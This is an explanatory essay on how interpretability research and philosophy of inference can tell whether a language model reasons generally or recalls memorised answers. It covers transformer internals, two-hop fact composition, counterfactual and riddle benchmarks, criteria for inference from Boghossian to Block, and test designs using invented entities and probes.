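# Distinguishing general reasoning from subject-specific memorisation inside language models

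## What is the difference between recalling an answer and working it out?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it by running it on a huge amount of writing and adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve its predictions. The trained model can answer questions about history, chemistry or arithmetic, using methods that came from training and that nobody programmed. A method may be a stored link from a question to its answer, a rule that works only within one subject, or a procedure that works on any subject. All three can produce the same correct answer to a familiar question.

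The difference between recalling an answer and working it out shows when a question is new. It also matters when deciding whether to believe a model's account of how it got its answer. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to narrow this gap by studying the computation inside the model.

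### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer's parts in a way many later researchers have adopted. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a long list of numbers called its embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, an older model, has 96). After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

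A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes at each layer and word position while processing a text, so they change with every input. Very roughly, the parameters store what the model has learned, and the activations reflect what it is doing with a particular question.

The residual stream's activations are the most useful to picture. The stream is a running list of numbers at each word position, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. It carries information between layers without processing it. An early layer can write something that a much later layer reads, and the information stays there unless a layer in between removes it.

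Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads move information from one word position to another. In the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model makes its prediction at the word "is", so information about Dallas has to reach that position, and only attention heads can move it there. Two separable parts of each head determine which positions it reads from and what it copies. The MLP processes the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

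Heads and neurons are places where computation happens, while a feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers link to a concept, such as "Texas" or "a capital city". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features in directions that combine many neurons. The term is used loosely, however, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the objects called features.

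A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task. Finding a circuit may not reveal what procedure its components carry out. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and then disabled them. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as disabling a different task's circuit did. Circuits built from single neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

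### From lookup to general procedure

Pure lookup is at one end of the range. It relies on memorised associations, which are learned links from a particular input to a particular output. These links do not extend to new cases, so a model has to learn each fact separately. For example, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind points out that knowing LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is not much help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

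The team came to this topic after partly failing to explain how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. It traced the recall to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not explain how those neurons did it. It concluded that for pure lookup there may be nothing further to explain. An intermediate step makes sense to a person when it represents a general property that helps to determine the answer. If a task had such a property, a learner could use it to make good guesses about new cases, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. So in pure lookup the intermediate neurons can only hold arbitrary mixtures of individual cases, say a 3 for LeBron James and a 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, which happen to add up to the right output, and the only full description is the table of inputs and outputs.

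If the argument is right, interpretability researchers can look for meaningful intermediate steps in the activations. A procedure with such steps may leave them visible there, while a lookup table doesn't have any.

Rules of thumb, as Google DeepMind calls them, fall between recalling an answer and working it out. For example, adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, including newly invented ones. The rule fails on "child", whose plural a speaker has to remember, and it doesn't help with German. A model that has learned this rule has learned more than a list of plurals, but the rule applies to only one subject.

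A general procedure is a learned computation that gives the correct result for any input of the right form, including inputs that never appeared in training. Schoolbook addition with carrying, for example, works on numbers nobody has added before, and a version that takes the number base as an input would also work in base 9.

Most real tasks mix recall and reasoning. Even the athlete task was not pure lookup, since some surnames hint at the sport. More importantly, a general procedure usually needs inputs, and these often come from memory. To complete the sentence about Dallas by reasoning, a model must still have memorised that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The way it combines these facts could be general. It could also have memorised the whole sentence with its ending. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined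 this sentence in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut running alongside it. It is therefore usually better to ask whether the step from the facts to the answer would still work for an invented city and state than to ask whether the model used memory or reasoning.

### What each method has to store

Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 relations to others, such as a mother, a boss and a best friend, all assigned at random so that no pattern helps with guessing. That makes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 single facts. A two-hop question, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", requires combining two facts. Bob's mother is the bridge entity, the unnamed item that links the two facts. There are 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 such questions.

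Picking out one person among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If each person has 10 relations, a model that memorises every two-hop answer separately has to store about a million bits, while a model that stores the single facts and combines them needs about 100,000. With N people and R relations, the totals are N × R² × log₂N and N × R × log₂N, so combining facts cuts the storage by a factor of R. The saving grows quickly with longer chains. At three hops, the same 1,000 people give a million questions but still only 10,000 facts.

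A transformer runs through its layers once, from first to last, for each token it produces. If an early layer retrieves Bob's mother, the model then needs to look up her boss, but the layers that hold that fact may already have run. The model would then need a second copy of the facts in later layers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) worked out and tested this limitation. The table uses an earlier estimate that a well-trained transformer can hold about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. It leaves out the capacity needed to store names and combine facts.

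| What the model stores | Items | Bits (approx.) | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two-hop answer | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Every single fact, once | 10,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Every single fact, twice | 20,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers on fictional profiles and measured how much information the models had learned. For models that answered two-hop questions directly, the measurements best fitted each fact being stored twice. Models that first wrote out the intermediate person seemed to store each fact only once. This makes sense because the written name goes back in at the first layer, so the model can use the same copy again. The capacity measurements are suggestive at best (on single facts, the models stored nearer 1.6 bits per parameter than 2). The pattern of errors is stronger evidence. Without written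 steps, models that had seen both facts separately could answer a new two-hop question only if the first fact had already served as a first step in other two-hop questions, and the second fact as a second step.

Models with limited capacity don't always learn the method that needs less storage. When Johnston and colleagues cut the number of relations to four and kept ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question, their small models used up their capacity memorising two-hop answers and answered no held-out questions correctly. They probably didn't switch to combining facts because learning the single facts would have meant losing answers already stored, so each small step towards the better method made performance worse. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from activations, recovered the bridge entity no better from models that combined facts than from models that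 memorised. Failing to find an intermediate step is therefore weak evidence of lookup, because the probe may have missed it.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an experiment with the same totals of 10,000 facts and 100,000 two-hop chains, but divided their 1,000 entities into two worlds of 500. Training covered every individual fact in both worlds, but two-hop examples from the first world only. New two-hop questions about the first world are a weak test, because a model could answer them with a second step that works only for entities it had already met in that role. Questions about the second world require a composition that works for every entity. A standard eight-layer transformer never got more than 1.2% of them right. Zhang and Chen then built models that run the same layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second run as an ordinary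 input token. When they scored only the final answers in training, two of their three designs became almost perfect on the second world. These are tiny models trained on an artificial language, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial systems, but the experiment does show that the results of such a test depend heavily on which questions are held back from training.

### Why correct answers do not identify the process

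Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the general point in 1972 that a system's correct outputs show that some process is sufficient for the task, but give little evidence of which one. This problem is worse than usual with language models, because their training text is so large that it may well contain the test question or a near copy of it.

An influential early response was to change the rules of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models did well on and wrote counterfactual variants, which call for the same kind of reasoning under unusual conditions. For example, they moved addition from base 10 to other bases, had Python programs count list positions from one instead of zero, and swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on the variant as on the original.

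GPT-4, prompted to work step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit additions right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether it understood base 9, Wu and colleagues asked it for the number that follows a given one in that base, and it was right 90% of the time. It did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which appear more often in text about computing, than in bases 9 and 11. This pattern suggests some memorisation.

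The same data are also evidence that the skill is not purely memorised. Models stayed above chance on most variants, and GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9 with 16 worked examples in the prompt. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and can coexist. They acknowledged that the method can err in both directions, because base-9 sums run to slightly more digits and may be harder, and because nobody can be sure how rare a "rare" condition was in training. The scores come from 2023 models and are now out of date.

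Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took the opposite approach, making the variants easier than the originals. They collected 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is no trick, because three days after Friday is Monday. The researchers gave each of nine models all 60 items ten times and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. None of the responses used a thinking mode, in which a model writes out extended reasoning before answering.

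The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles but 50.7% on the altered ones, where the plain answer was correct. A group of 100 human adults did better on the altered versions (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models gave a clever reinterpretation that the question did not need.

To test whether the models were relying on memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave each one the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern is about as clear a sign of recall as behaviour alone can offer. Fascendini and colleagues also consider a milder explanation, that it is statistically reasonable to expect a trick because nearly all text written like a riddle contains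 one. Some altered riddles are also odd questions, such as how a boat full of people can have more than one person on board, and a model might assume the wording is a mistake. Either way, the form of the question was driving the answer. The experiment doesn't establish how the same models would do if given time to write out their reasoning.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. The study's statistical estimates put its accuracy at 97.8% on genuine riddles and 91.1% on altered ones, and it gave a clever reinterpretation on only 3.4% of the altered riddles, while every other model did so on more than a third. It could recite 43% of the riddles almost word for word, the same share as Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated accuracy fell from 98.8% to 30.1% on the altered ones, so the amount each had memorised does not explain the gap between them. The scores also don't show what inside Gemini 3.1 Pro kept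 the stored answer from reaching the output.

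## What would make an internal process reasoning rather than association?

Researchers looking for reasoning inside a model need criteria for recognising it. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with people and animals in mind, and usually discuss the question under the name "inference". Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes an inference as a movement of thought, whereas an argument is only a set of statements, one of which is the conclusion.

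Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives the example of waking up and remembering that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Logicians call this pattern of inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q" modus ponens. Someone else could reach the same belief and choose the same shoes by association, where the thought of rain brings up the thought of wet streets merely because the two have often occurred together. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the first person's reasoning from the second person's association.

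### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian proposes the taking condition, which says that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of this. He defends it with the case of a depressed man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The second thought depends on what the first is about, but the man is not treating his fun as evidence of suffering, and nobody would criticise him for reasoning badly. Inference therefore requires more than one thought causing another because of its content.

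Boghossian thinks that in a real inference the premises become the thinker's reason for the conclusion. That reason can be good or bad, and the thinker is responsible for having reasoned well or badly, whereas people aren't responsible for how well or badly they digest food. He excludes machines because people hold a machine's designers or users responsible for its mistakes. His definition is partly a stipulation, since he says he is picking out the notion that matters to the theory of knowledge. He allows that a simpler notion, a step that depends on content, may cover what people call inference in animals and machines.

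The philosopher Mark Richard accepts that people are responsible for their inferences but denies that this requires control over making them. Suppose a light won't go on, and it occurs to Richard that he probably pulled out a wire while changing the bulb. The thought came automatically, but he can still check it or reject it, so it makes sense to hold him responsible for keeping it.

The best-known difficulty for the taking condition is over a century older than the condition. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined a tortoise that accepts two statements from a proof by Euclid and refuses the conclusion:

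- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles asks the tortoise to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C down with the other premises. But the tortoise can still ask why it should now accept Z, so Achilles has to add D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He then has to add E for the same reason. Some months later, he has written down a thousand and one steps and is no closer to getting the tortoise to accept Z.

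Drawing a conclusion requires something that applies the rule of inference, even when the rule is listed among the premises. At some point, it has to do this without consulting a further statement that the step is correct. A language model that had memorised every rule in a logic textbook would therefore still need a mechanism to apply them.

If taking is a belief that these premises support this conclusion, it looks a lot like Achilles's premise C. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, see a problem both in how a thinker gets such a belief and in what the belief then does. Suppose a detective believes that the fingerprints on the weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. She seems to have inferred this from a general principle about fingerprints, but that inference would need a taking belief of its own, and so on. Even if she has the belief, she still has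 to use it to conclude that the butler did it, and if that takes another inference, the regress starts again.

Boghossian once thought these regresses could not be answered, but now believes that both can. He thinks a thinker can get into the taking state by intuition, by seeing that whenever premises of this form are true the conclusion must be true. He illustrates what the state does with a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. This general intention controls each stroke without the player reasoning about it. The example makes it plausible that a general state can guide behaviour directly, but doesn't explain how. McHugh and Way had already objected that calling the taking an intuition leaves its role in drawing the conclusion unclear.

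Critics also argue that Boghossian's condition, that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, asks too much of simple reasoners. In one of his own examples, a boy playing hide and seek sees a girl's bicycle leaning against a tree and works out that she must be hiding behind a different tree. The boy may not have the concept of a premise supporting a conclusion. Boghossian replies that in quick reasoning the taking is tacit. This explains the example, but makes it hard to say what evidence would show that a taking was missing.

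Several philosophers have proposed weakening or dropping the taking condition. Wright (2012) concluded that it should be dropped, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that inference can be understood without it. McHugh and Way find it plausible that a reasoner treats the premises as support for the conclusion, which doesn't require representing them as support. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, gives the role of taking to a feeling that the conclusion follows. None of these proposals includes an obvious way to look for the relevant state inside a neural network.

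### A rule built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions* (2018), set aside questions of responsibility and ask what kind of mental step an inference is. They call the basic kind a bare inferential transition. A step from state A to state B is one if and only if it meets all three of these clauses:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that they are built from meaningful parts in the way a sentence is.
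2. The system has a built-in rule such that A fits the rule's "if" part and B fits its "then" part because of how A and B are put together. (The rule may also use the meanings of logical words such as "if" and "not".)
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the step from A to B.

A sentence, unlike a picture, has a correct division into parts. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words, and cutting it into "Bana" and "nas a" yields nonsense, but any piece of a photograph of a banana still shows part of the scene. Rules can use the parts of a sentence. For example, a system might have the rule that if X is an adjective-noun, X is a noun. Given the thought that Bertha is a brown cow, it will produce the thought that Bertha is a cow, and given the thought that something is a red car, it will produce the thought that it is a car.

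The account avoids Carroll's regress because the system does not have to store the rule as a statement. A rule is built in if, other things being equal, the system produces something that fits the rule's "then" part whenever something fits its "if" part. Not every built-in rule produces inference, however. A system built to move always from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows a rule, but that rule is about rain, whereas a rule of logic applies whatever the thoughts are about. The English plural rule from the previous section is similarly limited.

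Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such steps are often fast and unconscious, and they cite a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if P then Q" for two and a half seconds. The researchers then flashed P for 50 milliseconds, with masking images before and after to keep it out of awareness. Participants became quicker to process Q, but when the researchers flashed Q instead, participants did not become quicker to process P. Both ideas had appeared in the opening sentence, so an association between them should have worked in both directions. Researchers could use the same design on a language model, holding the associations roughly constant and varying only the form.

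Inferences and associations also differ in what it takes to break them. If a person learns that bananas are really red and that every yellow one was part of a prank, they stop inferring that a banana will be yellow. An association doesn't respond to reasons. It weakens through extinction, in which one item keeps turning up without the other, or through counterconditioning, which pairs the item with something of opposite value. A step can agree with logic every time and still be an association. For example, if someone eats a banana every morning and thinks about it every evening, the thought of the next day's banana may eventually bring up the thought of eating something yellow purely out of habit. The first thought supports the second, given what bananas are like, but that support no longer explains why the second thought occurs.

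The account has most trouble with steps that depend on meaning. A person who learns that an apple is red can surely infer that it is coloured. But the two thoughts have only the forms "X is Y" and "X is Z", and a rule connecting those forms would let a mind infer any property of a thing from any other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the person either also thinks that red things are coloured and applies modus ponens, or merely associates red with coloured, even if the step feels like inference. They point out that this is testable, since extinction should weaken the step in the second case. The reply is consistent, but it means classing much quick and sensible thinking as association.

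They also assume that the thoughts have sentence-like parts, so a neural network without such representations fails the first clause no matter how well it answers.

### Inference as refined association

Infants and animals have no language but sometimes behave as if they reason, which is a problem for the view that reasoning requires sentence-like thoughts. Cameron Buckner started from infants and animals in *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019) and rejected a sharp line between association and inference. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) summarises his view that the simplest inferences are judgements that the present case belongs to a certain kind because it resembles earlier cases of that kind. On this view, such judgements grow out of association but are refined enough to take context into account.

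Buckner gives the example of a lioness hunting giraffes. Lions usually leave giraffes alone, because a giraffe's kick can kill. Some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe can get stuck in a sandy riverbed and is then safe to attack. The lioness treats a giraffe as prey there and as a danger elsewhere. A fixed link from giraffes to danger could not produce this behaviour, but she doesn't need a stated rule for it.

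The account allows for bad inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a storm that leaves the sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe. The lioness cannot see the difference, so she attacks and gets kicked. They still count her judgement as an inference, though a bad one, because it is the same kind of judgement she made before. The models that found tricks in trick-free riddles made a similar mistake by treating a new case as one of a familiar kind. That might be poor reasoning by Buckner's criterion, but it would probably be association by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's.

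Buckner's criterion may let in too much. Nearly any network that has learned to group similar inputs could qualify, including one that has learned only which old question a new one resembles. Similarity also doesn't clearly explain the subliminal experiment, where the same two ideas supported a step in one direction only. But Buckner was describing the lowest grade of inference and was mainly concerned with practical decisions, so people may well also have a more demanding kind. Newen and Sreckovic's *Rethinking Inference* goes further and replaces the single dividing line between reasoning and association with a model that has several dimensions. Gottlieb and colleagues keep the line, and use the difference in how the two kinds of step can be changed to argue that language models only associate.

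### Steps that depend on what they are about

Shea's *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes between kinds of computation, so its criterion is probably the easiest of these to apply to a language model. Shea calls a computational step faithful to content if true inputs lead to outputs that are true or likely to be true. A content-specific step is faithful only because of the particular contents at its input and output, while a non-content-specific step is faithful whatever those contents are.

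Moving directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is content-specific because the step relies on the fact that dogs bark, so it can't be used to predict what parrots do. Moving from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is non-content-specific, because the same step would work for robins. If a system uses such a step to infer that Socrates is mortal, we have strong reason to expect it to infer that Oleg is skittish when told that all meerkats are skittish and Oleg is a meerkat.

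The step about Abe is general even though it concerns a particular bird and doesn't use a variable, a symbol such as *x* that can stand for anything. To show that a model has a general procedure, interpretability researchers therefore have to show that the model treats different contents in the same way, but they don't have to find something like *x* inside it.

Shea's category of non-content-specific computation includes more than bare inferential transitions. For instance, some AI systems store records of past situations and measure how similar each one is to the present. This step is non-content-specific because the system calculates similarity in the same way for every record, but it isn't a rule of logic and the records need not resemble sentences. General computation can be slower than a direct link, such as the one from "dog" to "barks", because any thought can combine with any other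 and the system has to find the relevant ones among a huge number. Shea thinks human concepts are useful because the same concept can take part in both kinds of process.

Whether a step is general or specific depends on the level of description. A neural network multiplies any input by the same parameters and adds up the results, so at the level of arithmetic everything it does is general. Shea is concerned with what patterns of activation represent, and at that level the step from an arrangement of edges to a shape may be entirely specific to those edges. He treats which steps in a given network are general as an experimental question, and cites signs that some transformer components perform fairly general operations, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence.

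A single step can be general in one respect and specific in another. Image-recognition networks often apply the same parameters to every region of a picture, so they treat all positions alike, but they may process different patterns of edges in unrelated ways. Similarly, in the dog example, a system with a direct link from "dog" to "barks" will give the right answer about an invented dog called Blicket, though it has learned only something about dogs. If blickets are instead an invented species, and the system learns that all blickets hum and that Oleg is a blicket, that link won't help it infer that Oleg hums. An experimenter who replaces only the names of individuals can therefore easily mistake a subject-specific rule for a general procedure.

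### Putting familiar parts together in new ways

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument about structure in 1988, against the neural networks of the time. Any fluent speaker who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A tourist who has memorised phrases from a phrasebook may know one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the difference by saying that thoughts have parts, and that the two thoughts about John and Mary contain the same parts in different roles. They argued that inference is systematic too, because people who can conclude P from "P and Q and R" can also conclude it from "P and Q".

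Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees systematicity. A programmer could build a network that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Defenders of neural networks have replied that a network may become systematic through training. This would show up in its behaviour, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why a mind must be systematic, and success on test sentences doesn't provide one.

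Shea's objection is perhaps more useful here. Showing that representations have parts that recombine doesn't establish how the system processes them. A network could represent both sentences with the same parts and still have a separately learned reaction to each. A system can also run a uniform procedure on records that have no sentence-like structure. Evidence that a model builds "Mary loves John" out of reusable parts is therefore not yet evidence that it reasons about Mary in a general way.

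In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans had proposed a similar requirement for individual thinkers, now known as the generality constraint. If a person can think that *a* is F, and also has the idea of being G, they must be able to think that *a* is G. Somebody who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad can also think that John is sad. Evans's reason was that thinking that John is happy involves two abilities, thinking of John and thinking of happiness, and each can be used without the other.

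The constraint needs limits, because it's unclear whether anybody can really think that Julius Caesar is a prime number. Evans restricted it to properties that suit the kind of thing in question. Peter Carruthers has argued that even this restricted version is too strict for animals, which may be able to combine a concept with many others but not all. The same issue arises in language models as a matter of degree. A model might use a new name correctly in sentences about place and parentage but not in sentences about chemistry, and Evans's constraint provides no threshold for how many gaps are too many.

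### A machine that only looks things up

All of these criteria concern what happens inside the system, and Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* contains the classic argument for why they must. Block imagined a machine built to hold a typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length and keep those in which the machine's replies make sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the person's next sentence, it finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and it repeats this process until the hour is over.

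Block's machine, which takes its replies from a list written by its programmers, would answer as sensibly as they wanted. Block concluded that it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. If he is right, two systems can behave identically for an hour while only one of them reasons.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if a speaker had only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the list would need 10<sup>100</sup> conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This doesn't defeat Block's argument, which only needs the machine to be possible in principle, but it is a strong objection to a language model working this way, because the model has limited storage. The previous section showed how quickly memorising every two-hop answer comes to need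 more storage than combining facts, and Shea describes the same growth for any table that has to list each possible sequence of inputs.

Tests with invented names rely on this growth. Block's full machine would pass such a test because its list would include the conversations that introduce the names, but a table of realistic size would fail. There are about 12 million five-letter strings, so an experimenter can choose three names in roughly 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> ways, far more than any training text could cover. A model that succeeds on randomly chosen names almost certainly has not stored the answer to the exact question.

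It rules out much less about the process as a whole. A neural network can reuse the result of an early layer many times in later layers, so even a network built from content-specific steps does not work like one big table. A collection of narrow rules, each covering many cases, is a more realistic alternative to reasoning than Block's list.

### Competence and performance

People who know how to add still make mistakes when they are tired. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. In some forms of aphasia, brain damage stops a person from producing sentences even though their knowledge of the language is intact.

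Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on this distinction when they say that a built-in rule operates "other things being equal". They define a performance error as one that comes from outside the system, either because another system interrupts it or because something goes wrong at a lower level, such as in the neurons. Suppose a knock on the head makes someone conclude from two ordinary premises that Bob Dylan is Jesus. A sceptic could say that this person was always following a strange rule with a clause about knocks on the head. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that the blow is an outside cause, so the rule is still modus ponens. They accept that, on this view, a mind could have a rule built in and follow it only a small percentage of the time.

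One answer, right or wrong, can't establish whether a model is applying a rule. A right answer may come from an association that happens to agree with the rule. For example, a model that always answers with the second half of an "if" sentence will get every modus ponens question right. Its mistake shows only when it is given "if P then Q" and "not P" and still answers Q, which doesn't follow.

Someone can excuse any failure as a performance error, so this explanation is useful only if it names a cause and predicts where the errors will occur. For example, the extra digits alone can't explain GPT-4's trouble with addition in base 9, because GPT-4 did better in base 8, where sums are at least as long.

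A transformer may fail a two-hop question because it runs out of layers before it can look up the second fact. If it succeeds when it writes down the person who links the two facts, even for people who never appeared in a two-hop question in training, it is reasonable to say that the model can combine facts but ran out of layers. One could also say that it has the rule for combining facts only when it writes out the intermediate step. The scores are consistent with both descriptions, so choosing between them requires evidence about the mechanism.

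### What invented entities can decide

The criteria lead to different predictions about what will happen when an experimenter replaces familiar entities with invented ones and supplies the facts about them in the question. The predictions below assume that the system can read the new names and tell them apart, since a failure to do so would count as a performance error under any of the criteria.

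| Criterion | Expected result with invented entities | What the test cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Taking condition | No definite result. A thinker who sees the support should still draw the conclusion, but so may a system with no such state. | The whole criterion: whether anything took the premises as support, or is responsible for the conclusion. |
| Bare inferential transition | The step still works for every item of the right form, apart from performance errors. | Whether the representations have sentence-like parts, and whether their form caused the step. |
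| Refined association (Buckner) | The step works where the new case resembles familiar ones, and gets less reliable as the resemblance fades. | Whether similarity or a formal rule was at work, if all the invented cases closely resemble familiar ones. |
| Non-content-specific computation | The step works equally well for new individuals, new categories and new relations. A content-specific step fails once the content it depends on is gone. | Whether the step is general, if only the names of individuals are new. Also whether a general step is one of logic. |
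| Systematicity | A system that handles "Dax loves Wug" also handles "Wug loves Dax". | Whether the design guarantees this or training happened to produce it, and whether general processing follows. |
| Generality constraint | A new name combines at once with every suitable property the system can already represent. | Whether untested combinations would work, and whether the system has thoughts at all. |
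| Lookup table, for comparison | A table of realistic size has no entry and fails. Block's unlimited table passes. | Whether a system that passes has one general procedure or many narrow rules. |

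## How do tests with invented entities work, and what can they show?

Invented entities make it very unlikely that the model has memorised the answer, but it still needs something to reason from. Researchers can state facts about the entities in the prompt, use bare patterns instead, or train the facts into the model. The possible explanations for a correct answer depend on which method they use.

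### Four ways to build the test

The simplest design puts made-up names and the facts about them in the prompt: "Zorl lives in Quenby. Quenby is in Tharn. Which country does Zorl live in?" The researcher writes the same question about Ana, Lisbon and Portugal and compares the results. The wording and the number of steps stay the same, and the model doesn't have to remember anything about the entities. But because the answer is in the prompt, a model that always picks the last place mentioned would get this question right. A good test therefore adds irrelevant people and places and shuffles the sentences. The relations "lives in" and "is in" are still familiar, so the model could use a rule that works only for places.

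*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses a similar design. Its 260 multiple-choice questions state a fact, such as "A box is brown", and then ask for the colour of the box. A box is not an invented entity, but the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, so the questions test how a model handles multiple choice without testing what it knows.

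In another design, researchers rename all the terms in a familiar problem. In the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, the three might become a dax, a wug and a fep, and "eats" might become "blicks". The solution keeps the same structure, so a model may recognise the puzzle by that structure and recite the usual solution with the new words filled in. Changing one of the rules so that the usual solution fails would expose this. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because keeping track of several new words is itself difficult. Researchers can estimate that difficulty by asking the model to repeat what the new words mean.

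Researchers can also remove the subject matter and use arbitrary tokens in abstract patterns. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses the patterns ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. After seeing "dax fep dax", a model should complete "wug blick" with "wug". The rule stays the same while every symbol changes, and a computer can generate as many examples as needed. Success doesn't show how much of ordinary reasoning works this way, since matching and copying symbols is only a small part of it. The symbols are often ordinary tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary, in which case only their combination is new.

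In the last design, the researcher trains the model on made-up facts, as Johnston and colleagues did with their fictional profiles. The researcher later asks questions without repeating the facts, so the model has to recall them as well as combine them. This design is the closest to how a model ordinarily uses its knowledge, and the researcher knows exactly which facts and combinations the model has seen. But the model may fail because of how training stored the facts, even if it would have combined them correctly had they been in the prompt. If the training text includes examples of combined facts, the model may also have learned from them the procedure that the researcher hoped to find.

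### Reading information from activations

If a model passes one of these tests, a researcher can record its activations on many prompts and train a probe to predict the result of an intermediate step from them, to check whether the model computed that step.

The probe itself may memorise. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that seems to read a word's grammatical category from a language model. The probe may instead be identifying the word and linking it to a category. Similarly, a probe that names the country from the activations for Lisbon, Oslo and Cairo may have learned only three separate city-country links. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains one remedy, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label and train the probe on those labels. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the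 real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence of what the model represents.

A more direct check is to train the probe on some entities and test it on others. For example, a researcher could use one set of names to train it to tell whether the person in the question came first or second in the prompt, then test it on invented names. If it still works, the model probably represents order in a similar way regardless of who the people are.

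A probe can find information that later layers of the model may not use, which is why Barez and colleagues don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3 14B. Probes could often recover which broader category an item belonged to, but changing the corresponding directions in the activations had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions. In two Llama models, the probes' accuracy and the effect of changing the directions were both relatively high.

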